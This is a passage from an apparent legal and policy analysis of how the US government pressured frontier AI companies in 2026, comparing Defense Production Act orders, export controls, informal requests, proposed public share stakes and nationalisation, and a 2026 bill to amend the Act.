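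Officials who wanted to enforce the reporting half would most naturally use the Defense Production Act. Section 705, the power to obtain information that Biden used, would probably support a properly issued rule requiring incident reports. It would not support the other half, because it does not let the government make companies repair their models.

### The request about cryptography

The most recent of these measures concerned research rather than products. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Both companies had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet and told the government about them.

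The companies' joint statement of December 5 did not announce a pause. They said that they had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods and were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks. They seem to have partly agreed with the agency's aims but decided to keep control of the research. This also suggests that they felt able to refuse a pause, or at least to put it off.

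The NSA has a long history of such requests. In 1977 one of its employees warned an engineers' association that publishing papers on cryptography could violate export control law. Academics objected, and the agency later settled for a voluntary scheme in which authors could send it their papers before publication. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, so a company ordered not to publish its research would have a better free speech argument than one ordered not to sell access to a model. An order to stop the research altogether would be harder to classify.

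### How the measures compare

| Measure | Legal basis | What the government wanted | Could a company refuse? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | No specific statute | Up to 30 days' early access | Yes, on paper | The company, except that the NSA chose which models counted |
| June 12 export controls | Export Control Reform Act | No foreign access without a licence | Only by suing or risking prosecution | Commerce |
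| GPT-5.6 release | A request | A start with about 20 companies | Yes, at the risk of an order | OpenAI in law, the government largely in practice |
| October directive | No statute reported | Reports and repairs after incidents | Unclear | The task force set the duty and companies did the work |
| Cryptography request | A request | A pause, then a small coordinated team | Apparently | The companies |

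All five left the companies' shareholders and managers in place. None was compelled production, because nobody ordered a company to supply the government with goods or services. The export controls were regulation by order, and the directive was presented as the same. The other three depended on consent, though OpenAI's consent to limit GPT-5.6 was not entirely voluntary.

### How a power works without being used

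James Baker, the former appeals judge, noted in his study of the Act that it gives officials leverage even when they never invoke it. A company that knows it could receive an order may prefer to negotiate so that it can influence the terms. Hegseth used that leverage openly when he made his threat in February, but more often officials don't have to mention the law.

Suppose a company expects to earn $50 million a day from a new model, and officials ask it to wait 12 days. Agreeing would cost $600 million. If the company refuses, officials might issue an order that keeps the model off the market for 60 days, which would cost $3 billion. On those figures alone, the company should agree if it thinks the chance of an order is above 20%.

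The threat can work even if the order would be unlawful. If a court would take two months to strike the order down, the company would still lose the $3 billion. If a court would suspend it within ten days, the order would cost the company only $500 million, so the company would be better off refusing even if the order were certain to be issued. Slow courts therefore help officials as much as broad statutes do, and a company that releases a new model every few months is especially vulnerable to this pressure.

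#### Informal priorities in the Vietnam War

Eastern Air Lines sued the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas after about 90 passenger jets arrived late in the 1960s. The manufacturer blamed the Vietnam War, because military orders had taken priority for engines and other parts. Officials had often asked companies informally to put military work first, without issuing rated orders. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million.

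In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court threw out the award and ordered a new trial. It held that the Act's protection from liability could also cover delays caused by informal priorities. The government could have issued formal orders, so punishing a company for cooperating before it had to would have made little sense.

The *Eastern* ruling makes informal pressure more effective, because a company that agrees to a defence request may not have to compensate customers it fails to supply on time. It also lets the government get the benefit of the Act without the paperwork that would show a court or Congress what it had done. But the requests in *Eastern* were for military supplies, which the Act plainly covers. OpenAI could not safely have relied on the ruling if a customer had sued over the limited release of GPT-5.6, since officials wanted the company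 to delay sales and apparently never mentioned the Act.

#### When a threat becomes unconstitutional

The leading modern case on coercion by threat is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurance companies in New York. According to the NRA, a gun rights group, she told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its violations of insurance law if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the NRA's lawsuit to continue. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not use their regulatory power to coerce third parties into suppressing its speech.

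To tell persuasion from coercion, the Court looked at the official's words and tone, whether she had power over the listener, whether the listener understood her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences. The October directive looks coercive under this test. It warned that failures would not be tolerated, and the task force's leaders include the head of an agency that can investigate companies for unfair practices. The request to OpenAI was milder in tone, but the government had just shown what it could do.

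Coercion alone does not establish a claim under *Vullo*, which concerns threats meant to punish or suppress speech. An official who wants a model withheld because it is good at hacking can say that he does not care about the company's opinions. Anthropic had better evidence than OpenAI of hostility to its views, since Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. But Commerce had issued them, and the government's pressure on OpenAI two weeks later made it harder to argue that Anthropic was being singled out.

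A company also has to be willing to sue. OpenAI had little reason to, since it got its full release within two weeks and would need the government's goodwill for its next model. Even the NRA's victory had limited effect. An appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from paying damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Officials can therefore achieve a lot through informal pressure before any judge considers it.

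### Proposals for public ownership

None of these measures involved shares, but in June, the month of the order, Trump began to talk about the government owning part of the AI industry. He said that he would meet "12 or 15 executives" to discuss giving something back to the public, and that federal stakes would "create almost a partnership" with Americans. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), which collects these remarks from several news outlets, interprets them as a demand for a cut in exchange for leaving the companies alone.

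The most specific figure came from OpenAI. The Financial Times reported on July 2 that the company had proposed giving the government 5% of its shares in the hope of easing political pressure. At the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round, that stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. No agreement had been reached at that point.

A stake that small would not be nationalisation, but the gift may not have been voluntary. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government which vets models before release can extract concessions because it can delay a company's revenue. Shares would be an obvious concession to ask for. There is no evidence that officials made GPT-5.6's release depend on receiving shares, though the offer became public six days before the government approved the broad launch.

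Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public stake of 50%, ten times the size of OpenAI's offer, but Congress has not enacted the proposal. If the shares carried ordinary votes, the government could block any resolution that needed a majority, and could pass one with the support of a single other shareholder. It would effectively control most boards, so this would be nationalisation by transfer of ownership, or very close to it. Shares without votes would give the public half of any dividends but give the government no say in management.

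Whether the government had to pay for the shares would depend on how it acquired them. If Congress took half of a company, the shareholders would be entitled to compensation. If it imposed a tax that companies had to pay in new shares, the government would argue that it owed nothing, because courts rarely treat a tax as a taking. That argument would face a serious challenge if the tax applied only to a handful of named companies and they could pay it only by giving the government control.

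### Is this "soft nationalisation"?

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, researchers at the think tank Convergence Analysis, predicted much of this. They expected "progressively increasing government control over frontier AI labs via iterative policy levers", which they called soft nationalisation. They doubted that the government would bring AI development into a single state project, as it had done with the atomic bomb, because the companies were too large and too closely tied to the rest of the economy, and because American policymakers preferred private competition.

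They reasoned that private American companies lead in a technology that will matter for national security, and that the government is determined to keep its military and technological superiority. They therefore expected the government to take more control as its worries grew, and to stop when it had enough. They listed 13 sets of levers over areas such as customers, deployment, research, staff and shareholdings. Each set ranged from ordinary regulation to nearly full control, with total nationalisation as a last resort.

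The predictions were largely right about the kinds of measures to expect. In 2026 officials restricted customers and deployment, barred some Anthropic staff from using the company's own models, tried to influence research and discussed taking shares in companies. The predicted trigger was also right: a jump in a capability that matters for security, which Mythos had shown in hacking by April.

One of their forecasts looks less accurate. They expected the government to avoid slowing American AI unless rivals such as China agreed to do the same. Without such an agreement, officials then took one leading model off the market, delayed another and reportedly asked for a pause in research. These actions suggest that officials will accept some delay when they are frightened of a particular capability. A defender of the thesis could call them exceptions, because the interruptions were short and mostly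 concerned release.

Government pressure on AI companies also appears less deliberate than the word "levers" implies. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions in companies without clear rules. According to The Cairo Review, intelligence agencies, White House officials, Anthropic and its cloud provider seem to have improvised a decision in the Fable dispute. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and rented computing capacity to it, and a report by Amazon's researchers started the dispute. Cheng and Katzke's model, with the state on one side and the labs on the other, doesn't easily account for a company in that position.

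The thesis is also rather hard to refute, because if reporting rules, export controls and share purchases all count as steps towards soft nationalisation, nearly anything a worried government does will confirm it. A more demanding test is whether the controls accumulate. The Cairo Review describes three stages: the government gains visibility, then a say over releases, and finally a role in the company's operations, such as directing its computing capacity. By December, the government had made progress on the first two. It had some access to companies' operations through military contracts and joint testing, but it was not directing their computing capacity or choosing their research.

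#### The objection to the phrase

Governments control the release of many products without owning the companies that make them. An American drug company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and a delay can cost the company a lot of money. People don't usually call this nationalising the drug industry. By that standard, "soft nationalisation" is a dramatic name for regulation, and it may make sensible safety rules sound like confiscation. Anthropic itself wants a law that would let the government block unsafe models.

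The comparison is imperfect because the drug agency works under a statute, publishes its standards and has to defend its decisions in court. The framework for AI models was secret, and no statute required companies to follow it. A company that does not know the standard can't be sure it has met it, so it has to keep officials happy in general. That gives officials more influence than a regulator with the same formal power would have.

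Secrecy and weak legal authority are reasons to call a system arbitrary or unlawful, but they don't make the state an owner. The phrase combines a complaint about how much the government controls with a complaint about whether any law limits that control. Congress could settle the second by passing a licensing statute, and the government might then control releases more firmly than before. The phrase is useful for Cheng and Katzke's prediction that small measures will add up, but misleading as a description of any single measure.

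The conditions officials attach to a release are a better sign of when regulation is turning into something else. In June the main condition was a filter against a specific hacking technique, which clearly related to the danger officials had cited. If they began to withhold approval until a company changed its model's answers on political questions, dropped a customer or gave up shares, they would be using their power over releases to control the company's other decisions. If they withheld approval until the board replaced the chief executive, they would be choosing the company's managers, whether or not the government owned shares in it.

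## Does it matter which of the two a government uses?

The choice between ordering an AI company to supply something and taking the company over could affect whether its models stay among the best, who can refuse a dangerous use, who is accountable for mistakes, and how much power a president gains. The evidence on all four is thin. The United States has never nationalised a frontier AI company, and there is no sign that it has used Title I to make one supply a model. Arguments about the choice rely on the disputes of 2026, on other industries, and on forecasts by people who have worked in AI companies.

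### Would the company still build leading models?

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, thinks the United States would lose its lead in AI under government control. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he describes markets as a way of discovering which ideas work, because many firms try different ones. If the government co-owned AI companies, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support. He rejects both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (equity stakes or profit-sharing). He prefers broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

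His argument is strong against a takeover or a long series of orders, since either would let officials choose what a company works on. But a company can fill a rated order for a model it already sells and go on competing, so his argument against that kind of order is weak.

The greater danger to a company's research may be losing its staff. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier AI company, argues that such companies have no reliable method for building a leading model and depend on what a handful of researchers know. A company can't replace those researchers with money alone. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and still hadn't caught up by early 2026. Many top researchers are already rich, and California law lets them move freely to a competitor.

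jhallard traces what might happen if the government compelled a company to retrain its model without refusals. The company delivers, but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people leave within about a month, beginning with those who work on making models behave as intended. Their teams have to reorganise, which slows everyone else. Investors start to fear that the government will requisition the company's technology, so the company struggles to pay for the computing capacity it has already ordered. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats and more classified work, and security clearances then divide the staff. Officials end up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

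In what jhallard calls a thought experiment, the damage begins with an order to retrain, while the government has no shares or board seat. If jhallard is right about the staff, a forced redesign could hurt a company almost as much as a takeover.

A slowdown would matter because the American lead over Chinese companies is short. jhallard put it at about seven months in early 2026. If every step of a company's research took twice as long under state management while its Chinese rivals kept their pace, the company would lose half a month of its lead every month and all of it in 14 months. If each step took only a quarter longer, the lead would last 35 months.

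Investors have so far been less nervous than jhallard expected. In November 2026, nearly nine months after Hegseth's ultimatum and with one of the two designations still in force, Anthropic sold about $94 billion of stock. But Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demand, so staff who joined for its principles had good reason to stay. Nobody knows whether they would have stayed if it had complied.

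Scientists are sometimes willing to work under state direction. During the Second World War, many of the world's best physicists worked on the atomic bomb under army control because they feared that Germany would build one first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecasts a similar project for AI in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He admits that the government began the atomic project badly, with Enrico Fermi waiting months for an initial $6,000 in research funding. Researchers might stay in a state-run crash programme to beat a feared enemy, but they probably would not stay if the government took over a company to punish it for its principles.

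The government can't compel an AI company's researchers to stay under either approach, since Title I of the Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts and buying a company does not bind its staff. But their leverage may shrink, and jhallard calls it a "depreciating asset" because AI companies are automating their own research. A company that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers can collapse if government pressure drives them out. One with 15 executives overseeing automated research would be more like a defence contractor, which the government has long experience of managing. AI models already write most of the code at the leading companies, so a takeover that would wreck a company today might work in a few years.

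### Who could refuse a dangerous use?

A private company can restrict its model in the contract, in training, or with filters that check requests while the model runs. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon shows how much protection each provides. OpenAI disclosed parts of it after Anthropic's talks collapsed, and Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, examines them in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026).

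OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows any lawful use and refers to existing laws on surveillance and weapons. An amendment announced on March 2 adds that the military shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman points out that officials could still dispute whether this covers information on Americans that the system turned up while doing something else. The Pentagon also decides what the law allows at the time of use. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagreed would normally have to keep working and claim money later. If the deal is an "other transaction", a flexible type of agreement outside the usual procurement rules, OpenAI would have only the remedies it had negotiated.

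The filters could be a better safeguard, because they can block a request before anyone acts on the answer. OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud for this work and that it controls access and monitoring. Tillipman asks whether the filter or the promise of any lawful use would prevail if the two conflicted. Hegseth's January memorandum suggests the promise would, since in it he tells officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications.

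After a takeover, the same government-appointed managers would control the contract, the training and the filters. Engineers could object or resign, but there would be no separate company to refuse the government's demands. Whether that would be more dangerous than using the Defense Production Act depends on which risks one fears most.

Aschenbrenner expects that by 2027 or 2028 there will be some form of government project to build AI that matches and then far exceeds human abilities. He thinks the companies might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or merge more or less "voluntarily", without being literally nationalised. He presents the project mainly as a prediction, but he also thinks it is the best of several bad options. He argues that private companies could not protect their model weights from Chinese spies, and that competition would push them to cut corners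 on safety. A single project with a clear lead could use some of it to be more cautious, for instance by delaying a training run for three months. He is not confident that officials would do this well.

The companies' record gives him some support. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, observe that the founders of both companies feared what corporations would do with AI, then gave in to the same market incentives. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would have regulators block a model's release if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. He treats this as permission to harm up to 50. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't excuse a company from liability for lesser harms, but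 he is right to ask why a company should help set it.

In February 2026 the government wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions, but in June it kept a model off the market until the company had added a stronger filter. Officials who ran the company could have done both without negotiating. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features to reduce the risks of government control, so even people who take the idea seriously don't assume that a state project would be safe by default.

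If accidents and theft are the main danger, a single public project has an advantage, because it can slow down without a domestic rival overtaking it. If misuse by the state is the main danger, separate companies are safer. Orders to remove safeguards address both dangers poorly, because the companies keep racing each other but lose some of their ability to refuse government demands.

### Who answers to courts, Congress and voters?

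In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argues that neither a defence secretary nor a chief executive should set the rules for military AI. He accepts that companies may choose their customers and terms, but he would not want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 fighter and then decide which missions it could fly. He would let a company refuse and the government buy elsewhere: "Neither side gets to conscript the other." He wants Congress to decide which AI systems the military can buy and on what conditions, and what companies must or must not build into them.

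He tests this by imagining a different president in 2029 who wants to stop using models from Elon Musk's company xAI because it refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. People who want Anthropic to have a veto over Hegseth would probably not want Musk to have one over that president. A company's refusal also gives the public little lasting protection, because the government can find a less demanding supplier, whereas a statute would bind every supplier and every president until Congress changed it.

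Rozenshtein also believes that the threat to use the Act would never have arisen if Congress had already legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance. That is too optimistic, because the two sides could have had the same argument if Congress had set weaker limits than Anthropic wanted. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, would require Congress's approval before the executive branch deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse.

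Nationalisation involves Congress more than compulsion does. To nationalise a company, a president needs a statute and a large appropriation, so members have to debate the takeover and vote on it. But a department can issue a rated order under powers that Congress granted long ago. The law firm Jones Walker calls Hegseth's threat to make Anthropic redesign its safeguards probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. He made the threat in a 72-hour ultimatum, without public rulemaking or a vote.

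The choice also affects how likely the government is to be challenged in court. A private company that receives an order can sue, as Anthropic did over its designations. If the government nationalised the company, the managers it appointed would be unlikely to sue. Shareholders might, but those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have largely failed to undo their conservator's actions.

The public could gain some rights if the state took over an AI company permanently. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment binds Amtrak, the passenger railway, because the government created it for public purposes and permanently controls its board. If the same reasoning covered a nationalised AI company, its users could challenge political censorship by its chatbot under the First Amendment, which users of a private chatbot cannot do. The Freedom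 of Information Act also covers corporations that the government controls, although officials can withhold classified information and trade secrets.

A temporary takeover might not give users constitutional rights against the company. The D.C. Circuit held in 2017 that Fannie Mae had not become part of the government, even though a federal conservator was running it, because the control was not permanent. Congress could therefore put an AI company under a conservator for years without making its models subject to the Constitution. To give users those protections, Congress would have to write them into the law.

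### Are orders the milder tool?

An essay in the Hamiltonian Journal offers President Franklin Roosevelt's wartime economy as a model for AI. The essay points out that his administration worked in partnership with private industry to produce the weapons to win the war, without nationalising Detroit's factories or sending the army to seize General Motors.

US mobilisation in the Second World War is better evidence for compulsion than for purely voluntary partnership. The government halted civilian car production in early 1942, which left carmakers with few customers besides the government, and it seized coal mines and other businesses during labour disputes. Still, most manufacturers kept their owners and managers, and General Motors went back to making cars when the war ended.

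For AI, the strongest argument for orders is that officials can recover from their mistakes more easily. Suppose the Pentagon takes 30 units of a company's computing capacity for three months, then finds it needed only 10. The company and its customers lose something, but they resume business when the order expires. If officials instead take over the company, appoint a poor manager and lose the research team, returning the shares won't bring the team back. Orders also leave rival companies in place, so the government can compare their models and switch suppliers.

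This defence works for an order with a stated quantity, price and end date, but not for an order to remove a model's safeguards, because that could drive away the same staff as a takeover.

A more fundamental objection is that orders give the state control without responsibility. An official who orders a company to retrain a model has decided how it will behave. If the model then harms someone, section 4557 may protect the company from the victim's lawsuit, and the government also has broad immunities, particularly for combat. The company may still have to pay its own lawyers, as the makers of Agent Orange did. Voters may also blame the company rather than the government, because the product carries the company's name. If the state owned the company, the public would bear its losses, and Congress could question the people who ran it.

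This objection is partly right, because when the company has immunity and the government does not guarantee indemnity, both the victim and the company can end up worse off than the official who gave the order. The government could reduce this unfairness by promising indemnity in the contract.

But the objection compares the worst cases of compulsion with the best cases of ownership, and a state owner can be just as hard to hold responsible. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the main officials of any AI equivalent. A rated order leaves a clearer record than a takeover because it has a signature, a price and a delivery date, so a court can find out who wanted what. The charge of control without responsibility is most accurate when officials make informal requests. Commerce had to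 issue the export controls on Fable in its own name, but OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after a request, and the public can't inspect the secret framework behind it.

### What would each give a president who misused it?

David Sacks thinks the greatest danger is a state that owns the AI its citizens depend on. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports his response to Senator Sanders's plan for a 50% public stake. Sacks said he could "almost" support the plan as a penalty for executives who had frightened the public, but warned that nationalisation would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion". He said a "central government AI" could rewrite history, conduct mass surveillance of Americans and grant benefits only for approved behaviour. America might beat China, he said, and still end up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

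Thierer adds that officials already use whatever influence they have. Trump's administration used its golden share in US Steel to keep a plant open. The head of the agency that licenses broadcasters threatened their licences over coverage of the war with Iran. Neither case involved AI, but they make it easy to imagine an official pressing an AI company about its chatbot's answers if the government held a stake in it.

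Ackerman and Aschenbrenner see private control of AI as the danger. Ackerman describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs control. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls this a "sovereignty question" that the people must win, and he would pay the owners nothing. Aschenbrenner argues that a chief executive with vastly superhuman AI could overthrow the government, and would not need his employees' cooperation if AI had replaced most of them. He writes that courts, elections and soldiers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

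Aschenbrenner's point about employees applies equally to presidents. If AI can replace the staff who might resist a chief executive, it can also replace the soldiers and analysts who might resist an illegal order. A government project would then weaken one of the checks Aschenbrenner relies on to make it safe. Ackerman has a more immediate problem, because any power the state took from the oligarchs in 2026 would have gone to Trump. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts both that a private company lacks the legitimacy to make decisions for all of humanity and that a president could misuse a national project to undermine democracy.

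Suppose a president wanted AI to search Americans' messages for his critics. If he could only give orders to private companies, he would need one of them to supply the model. Several might refuse or sue, and some of their staff would find out what he wanted. If a single state project had replaced the companies, he could appoint a loyal manager and keep the work secret. With private companies, though, he might need only one that was willing. Tillipman recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff he expected at least one rival, presumably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. Having several competing companies may not prevent the misuse, but it would leave the president's opponents, journalists and judges with strong models of their own.

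#### Can private owners and staff hold a president back?

Defenders of private ownership reply that owners can sue, publish and resign. In 2026 they did all three.

Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction in California 17 days after it filed, but six months later it lost in the D.C. Circuit. The defeat may have made things worse for others. CCIA, a technology trade association, criticises the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

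**Publishing** objections worked faster. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott of OpenAI helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Altman announced the surveillance amendment three days after the original deal. But the amendment was modest, and Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic partly for speaking publicly. Under a state monopoly, customers would have had no rival to switch to, and secrecy rules could have stopped staff from explaining their objections.

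Resigning is the weakest of the three. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". One departure draws attention, but the company can hire someone else. Resignations constrain a company only if enough people with scarce knowledge leave together, and automation weakens that threat every year.

The check is therefore real but slow, and it depends on competition and on the staff's scarce knowledge. It can make an abuse harder and alert the public to it, but it can't reliably prevent one. The best practical reason to care which power a president uses is that a takeover would weaken all three parts of the check. If Congress made the staff federal employees, they would also lose the right to strike.

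### What goes wrong when people confuse the two?

Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act to nationalise AI companies, and in 2026 he called it "the lever of victory". He was more careful in an earlier essay, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, from Thanksgiving 2025. There he proposed waiting for an AI crash, then using the Act to set contract rates "just pennies shy of confiscatory" and putting the companies into receivership. He conceded that the Act might not allow outright nationalisation, and suggested that Congress could restore the lapsed requisition power or that a reshaped Supreme Court could overturn the steel seizure ruling.

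Both proposals go beyond current law, because rated orders are paid at the usual price and Title I does not provide for a receiver. Paying the owners nothing would also violate the Fifth Amendment. Ackerman's concessions are in effect a list of what would have to change before the proposals could be carried out.

Executives can make the same mistake. Fortune (2026) quoted Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, as saying he had been telling industry leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". This may be useful as a political forecast, but executives who believe the president can already take their companies under the Act may give up shares, safeguards or control over a release to avoid a seizure that Congress never gave him the power to make.

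A company that sells to the government may not be free to walk away, so calling its growing dependence on officials "mere procurement" is the opposite mistake. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, commanders relied on Claude so heavily that if Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. The General Services Administration has also proposed a contract clause for civilian agencies that would bar AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. A company that accepted the clause would keep its shareholders and board but give up some control over how its product behaves.

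The sums in Anthropic's dispute also show why the phrase is misleading. Its Pentagon agreement paid at most $100 million a year. On the lowest reading of Anthropic's own estimate, the government's measures could cost it $2 billion in 2026, 20 times as much. A customer that can cause such losses by leaving and telling others to leave has more power over a supplier than the size of its contract suggests.

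## How could Congress change the limits of the Act?

Title I, Title III and most of Title VII expire on a set date unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four sections that do not expire, which cover the limits on price controls and on orders for chemical or biological warfare work, the protection from liability, voluntary agreements, and the president's power to block foreign purchases of American companies. Members of Congress often use a renewal to change the Act's wording, so renewals are their most regular chance to decide how the Act applies to AI.

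### Four expiry dates in fifteen months

The Act's temporary powers expired on September 30, 2025. Congress restored them in November, extending them to January 30, 2026. In December 2025 it used the annual defence law to extend them again, to September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding law then moved the date to December 11. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gives the same date for a cybersecurity law in the package.

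On December 8, 2026, the Act was still in force but had three days left. That day the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the next annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The House had passed its own version in July, but both chambers still had to approve the negotiated one. A defence bill is a natural place for an extension, since Congress used one in 2018 and 2025. This one also covers subjects outside defence, such as water projects and forests. The Act would lapse again unless this bill or another one extended it in time.

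### What a lapse does to orders already placed

Under section 4564 of the U.S. Code, a lapse in the Act's powers does not affect the carrying out of contracts already made under it. It is less clear whether a company must still put such a contract ahead of its other work, because that duty comes from Title I.

Suppose the AI company in the earlier example had accepted the Pentagon's order for 30 units of computing capacity on December 1, for delivery from March, and the Act lapsed on December 11. The company would still owe the 30 units. If supplying them in March delayed private customers' orders, the company would rely on section 4557, which protects companies that comply with an order under the Act. A customer could argue that by March nothing required the company to put the Pentagon first. The company's argument is stronger, because section 4557 protects it even if a court later finds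 the order invalid, and Congress chose to make that protection permanent, so it still applies during a lapse.

If Title I lapsed, officials could not use it to issue new rated orders until Congress restored it. For military supplies they could use section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, or section 4882 of title 10 if war had begun or was imminent, but it is doubtful that either covers an AI model. An earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, included the whole Gulf War, so the armed forces can evidently fight without Title I for a while.

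If the Act lapsed, AI companies would no longer face the threat that Hegseth made in February 2026, but little else would change for them. The supply-chain designations and the export controls on Fable both relied on other laws, and officials can make informal requests without a statute.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

The most developed proposal is the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill numbered H.R. 7688. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it with members of both parties on February 25, the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. Its main changes for an AI company are these:

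| | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for a Title I order | "Necessary or appropriate" to promote the national defence | "Necessary" |
| Control of a material in the civilian market | The president must find that it is scarce and essential | The same finding, plus a declared emergency, for up to a year and a possible 180 days more |
| Maximum fine under Title I | $10,000 | $100,000 |
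| Where a company can challenge an action | Federal trial courts | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Shares bought under the Act | Not mentioned | Total government holding must stay below 15% |
| Expiry | December 11, 2026 | September 30, 2031 |

The House Financial Services Committee backed H.R. 7688 by 41 votes to 0 and reported it to the full House on April 15, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June, Davidson tried to attach the whole bill to the House's defence bill through an *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). In mid-August, three weeks after the House passed the defence bill, H.R. 7688 still had no companion in the Senate. It had not become law by December 8.

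A unanimous committee vote suggests that the two parties agree on much of the bill. It is weaker evidence that they agree on AI, which the bill mentions as one of six fields that a new subcommittee on emerging technology would study.

#### Limits on buying shares

The bill's limits on equity would make it almost impossible to use Title III to buy into a successful AI company. The manager of the Act's fund would first have to report that the company could not raise equity from private investors on commercially reasonable terms. Anthropic, for example, had just raised about $94 billion from such investors. Officials would also have to send Congress the terms of any investment within ten days, including any say it gave them in running the company, and sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible.

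Money would also be an obstacle. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for the Act in fiscal year 2027, which would buy less than 2% of Anthropic at its early-December share price. The Act's limits would matter most if an AI crash left a company in financial trouble, because the company would be cheaper to buy and could pass the private-investor test.

The bill would also strengthen the government's position, because a law that limits share purchases to 15% would imply that smaller ones are legal. It is doubtful that Title III currently lets officials buy shares at all. The limit would not apply to shares the government obtains under other laws, as it did with Intel. The Senate Armed Services Committee worked on that wider problem in its own defence bill, which would limit the Pentagon's direct equity investments, set up an oversight board and require briefings, according to Williams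 (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*.

### Would the bill have stopped an order to Anthropic?

According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let the president use Title I only to address a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. On that reading, if the bill had been law in February 2026, Hegseth could have sent Anthropic a rated order only to address one of these.

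The bill's text is narrower. It adds the emergency condition to section 101(b), which restricts the use of Title I "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market", but not to section 101(a), which contains the power to place rated orders. A draft listed at an earlier U.S. House hearing would also have required an emergency only for "certain authorities" under Title I. The narrower reading is more convincing because the drafters could easily have put the condition in section 101(a), where they were already deleting the words "or appropriate".

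The bill would probably not have stopped an order for Claude Gov. The emergency condition would not have applied, because the order would have supplied the Pentagon without controlling anyone else's access to Claude. Anthropic could have argued that the order was appropriate but not necessary, since OpenAI was ready to supply the Pentagon. But the test would still be what the president "deems" necessary, and judges rarely overrule a president's view of what the military needs.

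The condition would matter more to an official who wanted to ration AI chips across the whole market. Chips are clearly a material, so the president would need a declared emergency as well as the scarcity finding. The controls could last only about 18 months, including an extension for which the president would personally have to report to Congress. That would be the first limit in the statute itself on the kind of repeated orders that could amount to nationalisation. But the bill does not clearly prevent a president from letting the controls end and then restarting them, and a court might decide that computing time rented over the internet is a service, not a material.

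#### How easily a president can declare an emergency

Even if the Congressional Research Service's reading is right, a president could meet the condition quickly. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define an emergency. The president signs and publishes a declaration, names the statutes he intends to use, and notifies Congress. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to answer, which would have been enough time for these steps.

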